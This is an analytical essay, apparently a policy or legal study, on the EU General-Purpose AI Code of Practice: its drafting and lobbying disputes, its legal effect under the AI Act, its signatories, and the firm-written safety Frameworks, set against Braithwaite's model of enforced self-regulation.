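# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Co-regulation between Firms and the AI Office

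## What the Code is and why it counts as co-regulation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary guidance for developers of general-purpose AI models on how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with three chapters covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after several rounds of comment from AI firms, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate tool. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, has been able to enforce their duties under the Act since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers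 from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### The duties behind the Code

Article 3(63) of the AI Act, quoted in EIPA's *Understanding General Purpose AI*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A model's provider is the firm that develops it and places it on the EU market under the firm's own name.

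Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola, quotes the definition, which covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on a model. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and limit the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.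 The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations.

These are broad duties. A firm that reads in Article 55 that it must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not learn which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the Board must publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and the Commission may go further and give it general validity across the Union. (What a firm gains in law by signing is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

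EU product law normally leaves such detail to technical standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a code was used instead because general-purpose models were added to the bill late, the provisions on them stayed vague, and the standards bodies could not have filled the gaps before the duties began.

### Between self-regulation and state rules

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines co-regulation as a mechanism in which a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as firms, trade unions or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. Those parties may conclude voluntary agreements on the practical arrangements. The Commission checks the draft agreements against the law, and the act sets out what happens if a party does not comply or an agreement fails. In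 self-regulation, as the same document defines it, firms or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves" without such an act.

The Code fits the first definition on most points. Parliament and Council fixed the duties, Article 56 opened the detail to outside parties, public bodies checked the result, and the Commission could have written common rules of its own if the Code had failed. But in the 2003 model the affected parties agree on the measures themselves, whereas experts picked by the AI Office wrote the Code and firms could choose whether to sign it. The 2003 agreement also ruled out co-regulation wherever fundamental rights or important political options were at stake, and these are hard to avoid in a code that deals with discrimination, manipulation and copyright. The institutions replaced that agreement in 2016, so the exclusion no longer binds them,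 but the concern behind it arose again while the Code was being drafted.

Most commentators call the Code co-regulation. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Article 56 as a co-regulatory effort that resembles standard-setting but has looser rules, since no established standards body does the work. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) finds the same pattern in the EU's law on online platforms, where formally voluntary codes operate within a set of binding duties and can have legal consequences in practice. *Regulating AI Agents*, by contrast, classifies the Code as industry self-regulation because firms helped to shape it and keep wide discretion over how they comply. That classification seems to describe only part of the arrangement, since a provider that ignores the Code is still bound by every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

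Unlike the Code, the voluntary commitments of the AI Seoul Summit had no statute behind them. In May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. A firm that broke the promise risked little more than its reputation. Firms still make pledges of this kind. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have signed ten principles drafted by a British non-profit.

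A state can also write the detailed rules itself. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as a prescribed protocol for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Specific rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as regulators learn. Its argument largely assumes that regulators know too little to prescribe good practice but enough to judge it, and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so developers should not be left to judge themselves. Markus Anderljung later helped write the Code's safety chapter.

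The state also wrote a small part of the AI Act's detail. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office itself drew up the template for the public summary of training content, in parallel with the Code.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. A public consultation received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening plenary on 30 September. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a higher Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants for the first round.

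One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three others covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures against it, and the governance of risk within firms. The groups' five chairs and eight vice-chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and also considered gender and geographic diversity.

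The chairs then worked in rounds, publishing a draft, collecting written comments, holding meetings of the working groups, meeting the providers separately, and briefing the member states and the European Parliament. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments, and drew 354 submissions. The second followed on 19 December and drew 336, with a comment period that included the Christmas holidays. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, and comments were due by 30 March. The AI Act had called for a finished code by 2 May. The final text, with 40 measures, came ten weeks late and only about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

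The Code could change considerably between drafts. The second draft required signatories (the providers that sign the Code) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, and let them choose whether to consider a weaker class of additional risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, cites confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the discrimination risk to be made optional. The third draft made it optional, requiring signatories to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

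*Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that the members of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through protested that the assessment of several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary". The final text kept a compulsory list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over the model; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. It did not return discrimination to the list, but it partly restored fundamental rights elsewhere in the chapter, among the kinds of risk that firms must consider when they look for further systemic risks.

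The lobbying may have caused the change, which came after it, and the identical wording shows at least that two competitors had coordinated their request. But the chairs had a legal reason to make the same change, because the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

### Who had influence over the text

The campaigners complain mainly about access. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted fifteen US companies among those invited, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, for which they submitted questions in advance and voted on each other's through an app. They could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled the organisers saying that only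 minor changes were still possible. Some of this rests on anonymous interviews by groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, but nobody disputes that providers had separate workshops.

The Commission denied the charge. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported its spokesman as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which offers providers dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary because they are the Code's "main addressees". A better defence is that the unequal access had a legal basis. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who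 can sign the Code, and they know best how their models work.

Two further allegations are harder to assess. The AI Office hired consultants to help run the process, and campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman that these consultants had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. But the campaigners' sources said that the consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarised comments, and a public management expert the campaigners consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict. In June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US firms had been given exclusive access to the latest text. If true, this would matter more than the workshops,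 because the public saw no new draft between March and July.

Rightsholders objected to both procedure and substance. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council said the process was flawed and favoured the AI industry. Its secretary general, who had asked for a full list of participants but not received one, wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Writers wanted to know which individual titles a firm had used. They also saw the wording weaken. The third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on datasets bought or borrowed from others with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final text dropped that measure. Marcelin and Apraxine note that rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement for robots.txt, the file websites use to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone, although they found it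 inadequate.

Industry meanwhile complained of the reverse. Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. They had some independent support. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers listed three requirements in the third draft that he could not find in the law: outside evaluation of models before release, the check on third-party datasets, and steps to stop other firms' products from reproducing protected works. He did not call them unreasonable. His point was that a code meant to clarify duties may not create new ones, least of all through a procedure with almost no legal rules. (He overstated the case in writing that Parliament had no input and member states no oversight, since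 the chairs met both.)

In the third draft, the chairs had answered in general terms that the AI Act's provisions guided them on scope and that each measure had to be proportionate to the risk. The final text dropped the dataset check, one of Ebers's three examples, and kept the other two in some form. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement for outside evaluation and reported that the final text reflected most of the organisation's recommendations. This is evidence that a non-profit could influence the Code, though this one's founders include large technology firms.

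Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, claimed gains on fundamental rights and copyright but added that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Article 56 required neither a vote nor a consensus, so the chairs could keep rules that firms opposed, as they did with outside evaluation. Firms still had leverage because the code would have been close to worthless if no major provider signed it. Early in 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. No other participants could make a comparable threat, and drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest.

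### The safety chairs' advice

The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter issued their own statement on the day the Code came out, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but most of the statement is about what could go wrong with it.

The chairs said they had written the rules on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, so that assumption might soon be wrong. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, give firms a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, or consider measures other than computing power. If the rules were made to suit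 a handful of large developers, many of which sat in the provider workshops, a smaller firm that crosses the threshold later will have had little say in them.

The chairs advised reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders but through a simpler process than the original nine-month one. They recommended allowing emergency updates that could take effect at once in very rare cases, and having the AI Office issue guidance between updates. They also asked for an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and many more staff, with 100 in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole.

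Because the Code is voluntary, an emergency update would be complicated. The preamble to the third draft let signatories decide whether to sign any update, which would give the firms the same leverage over each revision that they had over the original.

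## What signing the Code does in law, and who signed

The European Commission has confirmed that the firms will keep that leverage. In its answers to providers' questions about signing, it says it will share any update with the signatories and invite them to sign the new version. A signatory may also withdraw at any time. Someone with authority to bind the firm, such as a senior executive, has to sign the form, but in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission describes a signature only as a signal that the provider intends to adhere.

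Signing the Code matters because of how the AI Act lets a provider use a code of practice. Descriptions of the Code often confuse this use with other legal effects, some of which the Code has never had.

### What the Act attaches to a code

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their duties, until a harmonised standard is published. (The wording follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) text of the Act, which marks this year's amendments.) If the AI Office asks a signatory about its copyright policy, the firm can show that it has carried out the measures in the copyright chapter, rather than having to build its own argument from the general words of the Act.

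The same two articles reserve a stronger effect for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that Europe's recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's answers on standards, this presumption is "unique to harmonised standards" and shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. No such standard exists for general-purpose models. The standards in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying work on standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first.

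The Commission's adequacy opinion of 1 August 2025, C(2025) 5361, is a judgement on the Code's text. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the Code lacks formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate", but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now and can reassess the Code later. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the AI Board also found the Code adequate. Neither body assessed any particular firm's conduct, and the duties only began to apply on 2 August.

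Article 56(6) originally let the Commission go further and give a code "general validity" within the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under the control of a committee of member states. The Act did not define "general validity", and it was unclear whether such a code would have had any force against firms that had not signed. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code had general validity "through its endorsement", but the Commission endorsed the Code in an opinion and does not appear to have adopted an implementing act for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since deleted the power, with effect from 27 July 2026, the date of entry into force given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

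Recital 41 of the amending regulation explains that codes of practice do not need approval by implementing act because they have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also makes clear that providers should be able to rely on any code that has passed the adequacy assessment (it cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for Article 55(2)). This removes a doubt about the Code's status, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, and a critic could have argued that nobody had approved this one in the legal sense. A recital cannot override an article, but it is good evidence of what the legislators meant.

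The European Parliament and Council also transferred that assessment from the AI Office and the Board, which made it jointly, to the Commission. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still write common rules itself, and those would bind every provider.

### Why "presumed compliance" is too strong

A firm that follows the Code therefore has evidence that it complies, and the AI Office may weigh that evidence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, begins with objectives that precede the commitments. Objective A presents the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

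Suppose a developer signs all three chapters and keeps every commitment. It tests a new model for cyber risk, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. Some months later, criminals combine the model with other software in a way the tests had not covered, and disable hospital networks in several member states. The AI Office suspects that the developer has breached Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

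The developer would rely on the Code under Article 55(2). It would produce its Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk, and its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office how it applied the Framework to this model. The AI Office would check both against the commitments and, in this example, find nothing missing. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to disprove conformity. Because it followed a code instead, the AI Office could accept all the evidence and still conclude that the developer failed to assess a risk it should have foreseen.

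The developer would no doubt answer that the Commission had found the Code adequate. This seems a strong argument against a heavy fine, and perhaps against any finding of breach, because firms ought to be able to trust official guidance. But the Commission assessed the Code in general, not this developer's tests. No court has yet ruled on how much protection adherence to the Code gives.

In practice, the gap between keeping the Code and breaching the Act may be small. With or without a formal presumption, the Commission would presumably have to prove an infringement before it fined anyone. The example is also somewhat artificial, because the safety chapter relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". Under its recitals, signatories should read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and should consider, as far as is reasonably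 foreseeable, the other software into which the model may be integrated. If the AI Office thought the developer's tests too narrow, it would probably argue that the developer had not kept its commitments.

A signatory that breaks a commitment does not automatically break the law, since the Commission can enforce only the duties in the Act. The AI Office would have to show that the lapse also breached a duty in Article 53 or 55. That should be easier once the firm has lost its main evidence of compliance, although the firm could still try to show that it met the duty in another way.

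### What signing gains, and what it costs not to sign

The main benefit of signing is that the European Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission also expects signatories to be trusted more because they are open about their measures. It promises them a lighter administrative burden, mostly because they can use a ready-made method, including a standard form for documenting a model.

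The Commission also promised that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it did not carry them all out immediately. The AI Office would consider the firm to be acting in good faith and help it to adhere. The Commission gave cybersecurity measures as an example of something that might take time. The AI Office gave up little by this during the first year, because it could not enforce the duties until August 2026. The Commission's answer gives no end date for the good-faith treatment, but the reason it offers, that the Code had come out "only recently", becomes weaker as time passes.

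Signing may also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount, but does not require it to reduce the fine because of them. The commitments would presumably lower the fine for a firm that had tried to keep them, though the Commission might be less lenient with one that had signed for the publicity and then ignored them.

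Sources disagree about whether signing the Code provides legal certainty. The European Commission offers signatories "more legal certainty" than other methods would. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because it is voluntary and adherence is not conclusive. They can both be right, since a signatory knows fairly well what the AI Office will look at first but can't be sure of the result.

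A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the European Commission, the provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. Throughout each model's life, the provider may also receive more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how such a firm complies.

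The gap analysis is only an example, and a firm could make its case another way. Still, a provider that rejects the Code may end up explaining, measure by measure, how its own practice differs. This could easily take more work than signing, at least for a large developer that already follows most of the Code's measures.

### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026:

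- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI;
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA;
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

The signatories include most of the leading Western developers, among them Mistral AI, the best-known European one. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many firms that chapter affects. For a small firm with a modest model, signing mainly means following the transparency and copyright chapters. A firm may also sign despite having reservations about the rules. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the AI Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe.

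#### xAI

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. In its statement on X in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

The Commission allows firms to sign by chapter, but a firm loses the benefits of signing for any chapter it leaves out. Beside xAI's name, the Commission notes that the company will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through alternative adequate means. So all four duties in Article 53 still bind xAI. Its copyright policy must identify and respect the reservations of rights that publishers and others use to exclude their works from text and data mining, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". That requirement comes from Article 53, not the Code, so part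 of xAI's complaint is about the law itself.

It is harder to see what xAI gained by not signing the transparency chapter, which is largely a form for recording information the Act already requires. xAI may have preferred to decide for itself how much detail to give.

#### Meta

Meta refused to sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

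The complaint about scope has some support, since the final text kept two of Martin Ebers's three examples in some form. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. The Code leaves a signatory unsure whether it has done enough, but a firm outside it has the same vague duties and less guidance on how to meet them. A provider that thinks one measure goes too far can decline it and show that it meets the duty differently, but it can't then keep the full benefits of signing.

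Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not reduce its legal duties. It must still comply with Article 53, apart from any documentation duties removed by the exemption for free and open-source models, and with Article 55 for models with systemic risk. By Meta's figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. Meta has more time for its older models because, as Latham & Watkins explain, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office can already enforce the rules for newer models.

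#### The Chinese developers

None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.ai, is on the list. Any of them that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as Meta. Because they are based outside the Union, these providers must also appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the documentation and answers to the AI Office. Several of these developers release their models openly. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and the training summary.

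### Is the choice voluntary?

Signing is voluntary, and Meta, a very large provider, refused. The choice whether to sign is somewhat more secure now that the Commission has lost its "general validity" power, because it can no longer raise the Code's status by an act of its own. But firms can choose only how to demonstrate compliance. The duties themselves are compulsory, and the Commission decides how closely to question firms that do not sign.

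A firm could fairly call this pressure, but whether it is improper depends on why the AI Office asks more of non-signatories. If the Office asks because it lacks information that signatories have already supplied, the extra burden results from the firm's own choice not to sign. If it kept asking after a firm had fully described its measures, the requests would start to look like a penalty for not signing, which the Act does not provide for.

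In September 2026, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework. Unlike the European Code, it has no law like the AI Act behind it, so a firm that declined to sign would not have had to prove compliance to the White House in another way. Meta and xAI had both objected to the European Code, but the absence of legal consequences may not be what persuaded them to sign the American text, which is also much shorter and differs in content.

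## The safety framework that each firm writes for itself

A provider that signs the Code's safety and security chapter promises to write its own safety rules, in a Framework, and to follow them. The chapter lists the topics a Framework must cover, but the provider chooses most of the content, including the point at which it would judge a model too dangerous to release. This is close to what scholars of regulation call enforced self-regulation.

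### Braithwaite's proposal

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) began with the problem that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. At an Australian drug factory he visited, the American parent company usually sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week at a time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors also tended to be better trained and to know where to look. Braithwaite still did not think the state could leave firms alone, because they may be more capable than the government of policing themselves without being more willing to do it.

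Under his proposal, the government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. A regulatory agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. Citizens' groups could comment before the agency decided, and the agency could not approve rules that fell below the minimum standards in legislation. The company would set up its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors would check that the group was tough enough. If management overruled the compliance director, the director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. A company that broke the approved rules would be breaking the law.

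### From finding a risk to reporting it

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has ten commitments, and most of them are steps in one cycle. Commitment 1 commits each firm to writing its own safety framework, carrying it out and keeping it up to date.

Under Commitment 2, the firm identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. The Code requires every firm to include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The firm must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that ranges from major accidents to the concentration of power. It then writes scenarios for how each risk could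 come about.

Under Commitment 3, the firm analyses the risks by testing the model, gathering outside information, working out the paths that could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, and a label such as "moderate" or "critical" can be enough. Under Commitment 4, the firm decides whether the risks are acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the firm adds safeguards and returns to the identification step. Commitment 5 deals with safety measures, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users. Commitment 6 deals with security, mainly against theft of the model. The firm reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report under Commitment 7. Commitment 8 requires it to make particular people responsible for this work, Commitment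 9 concerns serious incidents, and Commitment 10 requires records and, where necessary, public summaries.

A signatory must go through the full cycle before it releases a model, and again if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A serious incident or giving the model new tools could do this. Between full assessments, the firm runs lighter tests. For its most capable models, it must normally update the Model Report at least every six months.

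### What the firm decides for itself

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the firm's processes in general terms and, more specifically, to set out:

- when it will run the lighter tests;
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, and why;
- which safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
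- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed;
- who is responsible for managing risk;
- how it will update the Framework.

Firms can use a public example to help draft their Frameworks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has put one for a hypothetical developer into the public domain.

The risk tiers are the most important part of the framework. Under Measure 4.1, the firm must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, for example to allow for abilities that its tests may have missed. The firm must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but it may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable.

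The chapter does not say how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary. But each firm writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two firms with identical models could reach opposite decisions and both meet the commitment, as long as each could justify its criteria.

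### A timetable for one release

Suppose a firm notifies the Commission on day 0 that its first model with systemic risk meets the legal criteria, and plans to release the model on day 35. Measure 1.1 requires the firm to confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification (by day 28) and at least two weeks before the release (by day 21), so the earlier date, day 21, applies. If the firm planned to release the model after day 42, the four-week deadline would come first.

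The remaining dates, assuming no public holidays and a firm that uses all the time it has, are as follows.

| Day | What happens | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The firm notifies the Commission | Article 52(1) |
| 21 | The firm confirms its Framework | Measure 1.1 |
| 28 | The AI Office gets access to the Framework, five business days later | Measure 1.4 |
| 35 | The firm releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | Measure 7.7 |
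| 56 | The full Model Report arrives, if the firm qualifies for a delay of 15 business days | Measure 7.7 |

The firm qualifies for the delay only if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must also promptly supply an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

Testing has to start much earlier. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations and suggests a public call of the same length as one way to find outside evaluators. Together these take eight weeks, but this firm has only five between notification and release.

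### Does the AI Office approve the Framework?

The AI Office does not approve the Framework. The chapter's glossary defines "confirmed", the word used in Measure 1.1, as having the approvals that the "applicable governance procedures" require, which in practice means the firm's own. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy and, in the timetable above, would have one week to read it before the release. The chapter has no procedure for sending it back.

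The AI Office does not approve the Framework in advance. This is the largest departure from Braithwaite's model, and it leaves the firm with less protection.

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory promises to carry out its Framework, so a firm that departs from it breaks the Code, but not necessarily the AI Act. If a firm's Framework promises outside testers two months with each new model and the firm gives them only one, it has broken its own rule. But it may not have broken the law if one month was enough to evaluate the model properly. A firm that had promised one month from the start would have broken neither, which gives firms a reason to promise little. Braithwaite's agency could have sent such a modest rule back.

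The Code keeps other parts of his model in a weaker form. The public has no right to comment on a Framework, and the firm must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The firm must review its adherence to the Framework at least every 12 months and record any lapses, but Measure 1.4 does not require it to send the review to the AI Office.

There is also no equivalent of the compliance director's duty to report being overruled. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee. The AI Office might learn of such a rejection from the Model Report, which must describe how the firm decided to proceed. The Office could also ask for the firm's records of key decisions.

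The Code most closely resembles Braithwaite's model in requiring firms to write their own rules and in setting a public minimum that those rules must meet. Even this resemblance is limited, because only signatories have promised to produce a Framework.

### Two firms on cyber offence

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole Code, and each has one safety document for legal purposes and another of its own. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other legal requirements, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its Framework under the Code and exists alongside its Preparedness Framework.

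OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by their capability for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives no more help than public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial advantage, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model equipped with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and execute a novel attack given only a general goal.

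Anthropic has two tiers, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises as meaningful assistance and complete autonomous cyber operations. Its top tier looks similar to OpenAI's. Its lower tier seems to cover most of OpenAI's Tier 2 and perhaps part of Tier 1, so a tier's number means little outside the firm that defined it.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell when a model has reached a tier. OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds measurable and sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but its summary does not give the scores, and the final determination reflects a "holistic judgment". The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's thresholds as qualitative. OpenAI's summary does not match safeguards to each cyber tier. The full Framework must do so, and the AI Office can check whether it does.

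OpenAI's summary describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but Measure 4.1 does not let a firm replace tiers with another method for this risk. Anthropic has two tiers for manipulation, which it also treats as exploratory.

Both firms' legal documents define systemic risk to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither the AI Act nor the Code contains these figures, which match the ones in California's law. The thresholds that firms chose for themselves vary widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion.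 A number in legislation appears to have led two competitors to adopt the same threshold for the size of a harm, but it does not set the probability of that harm they may accept.

### What outside assessments have found

Outsiders cannot fully check whether a firm complies with the safety chapter, because firms need to publish only summaries. Most assessments therefore compare public documents with the Code or another standard. An early one, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, collected passages relevant to the Code's third draft from more than a dozen companies' documents, and expressly made no finding on compliance.

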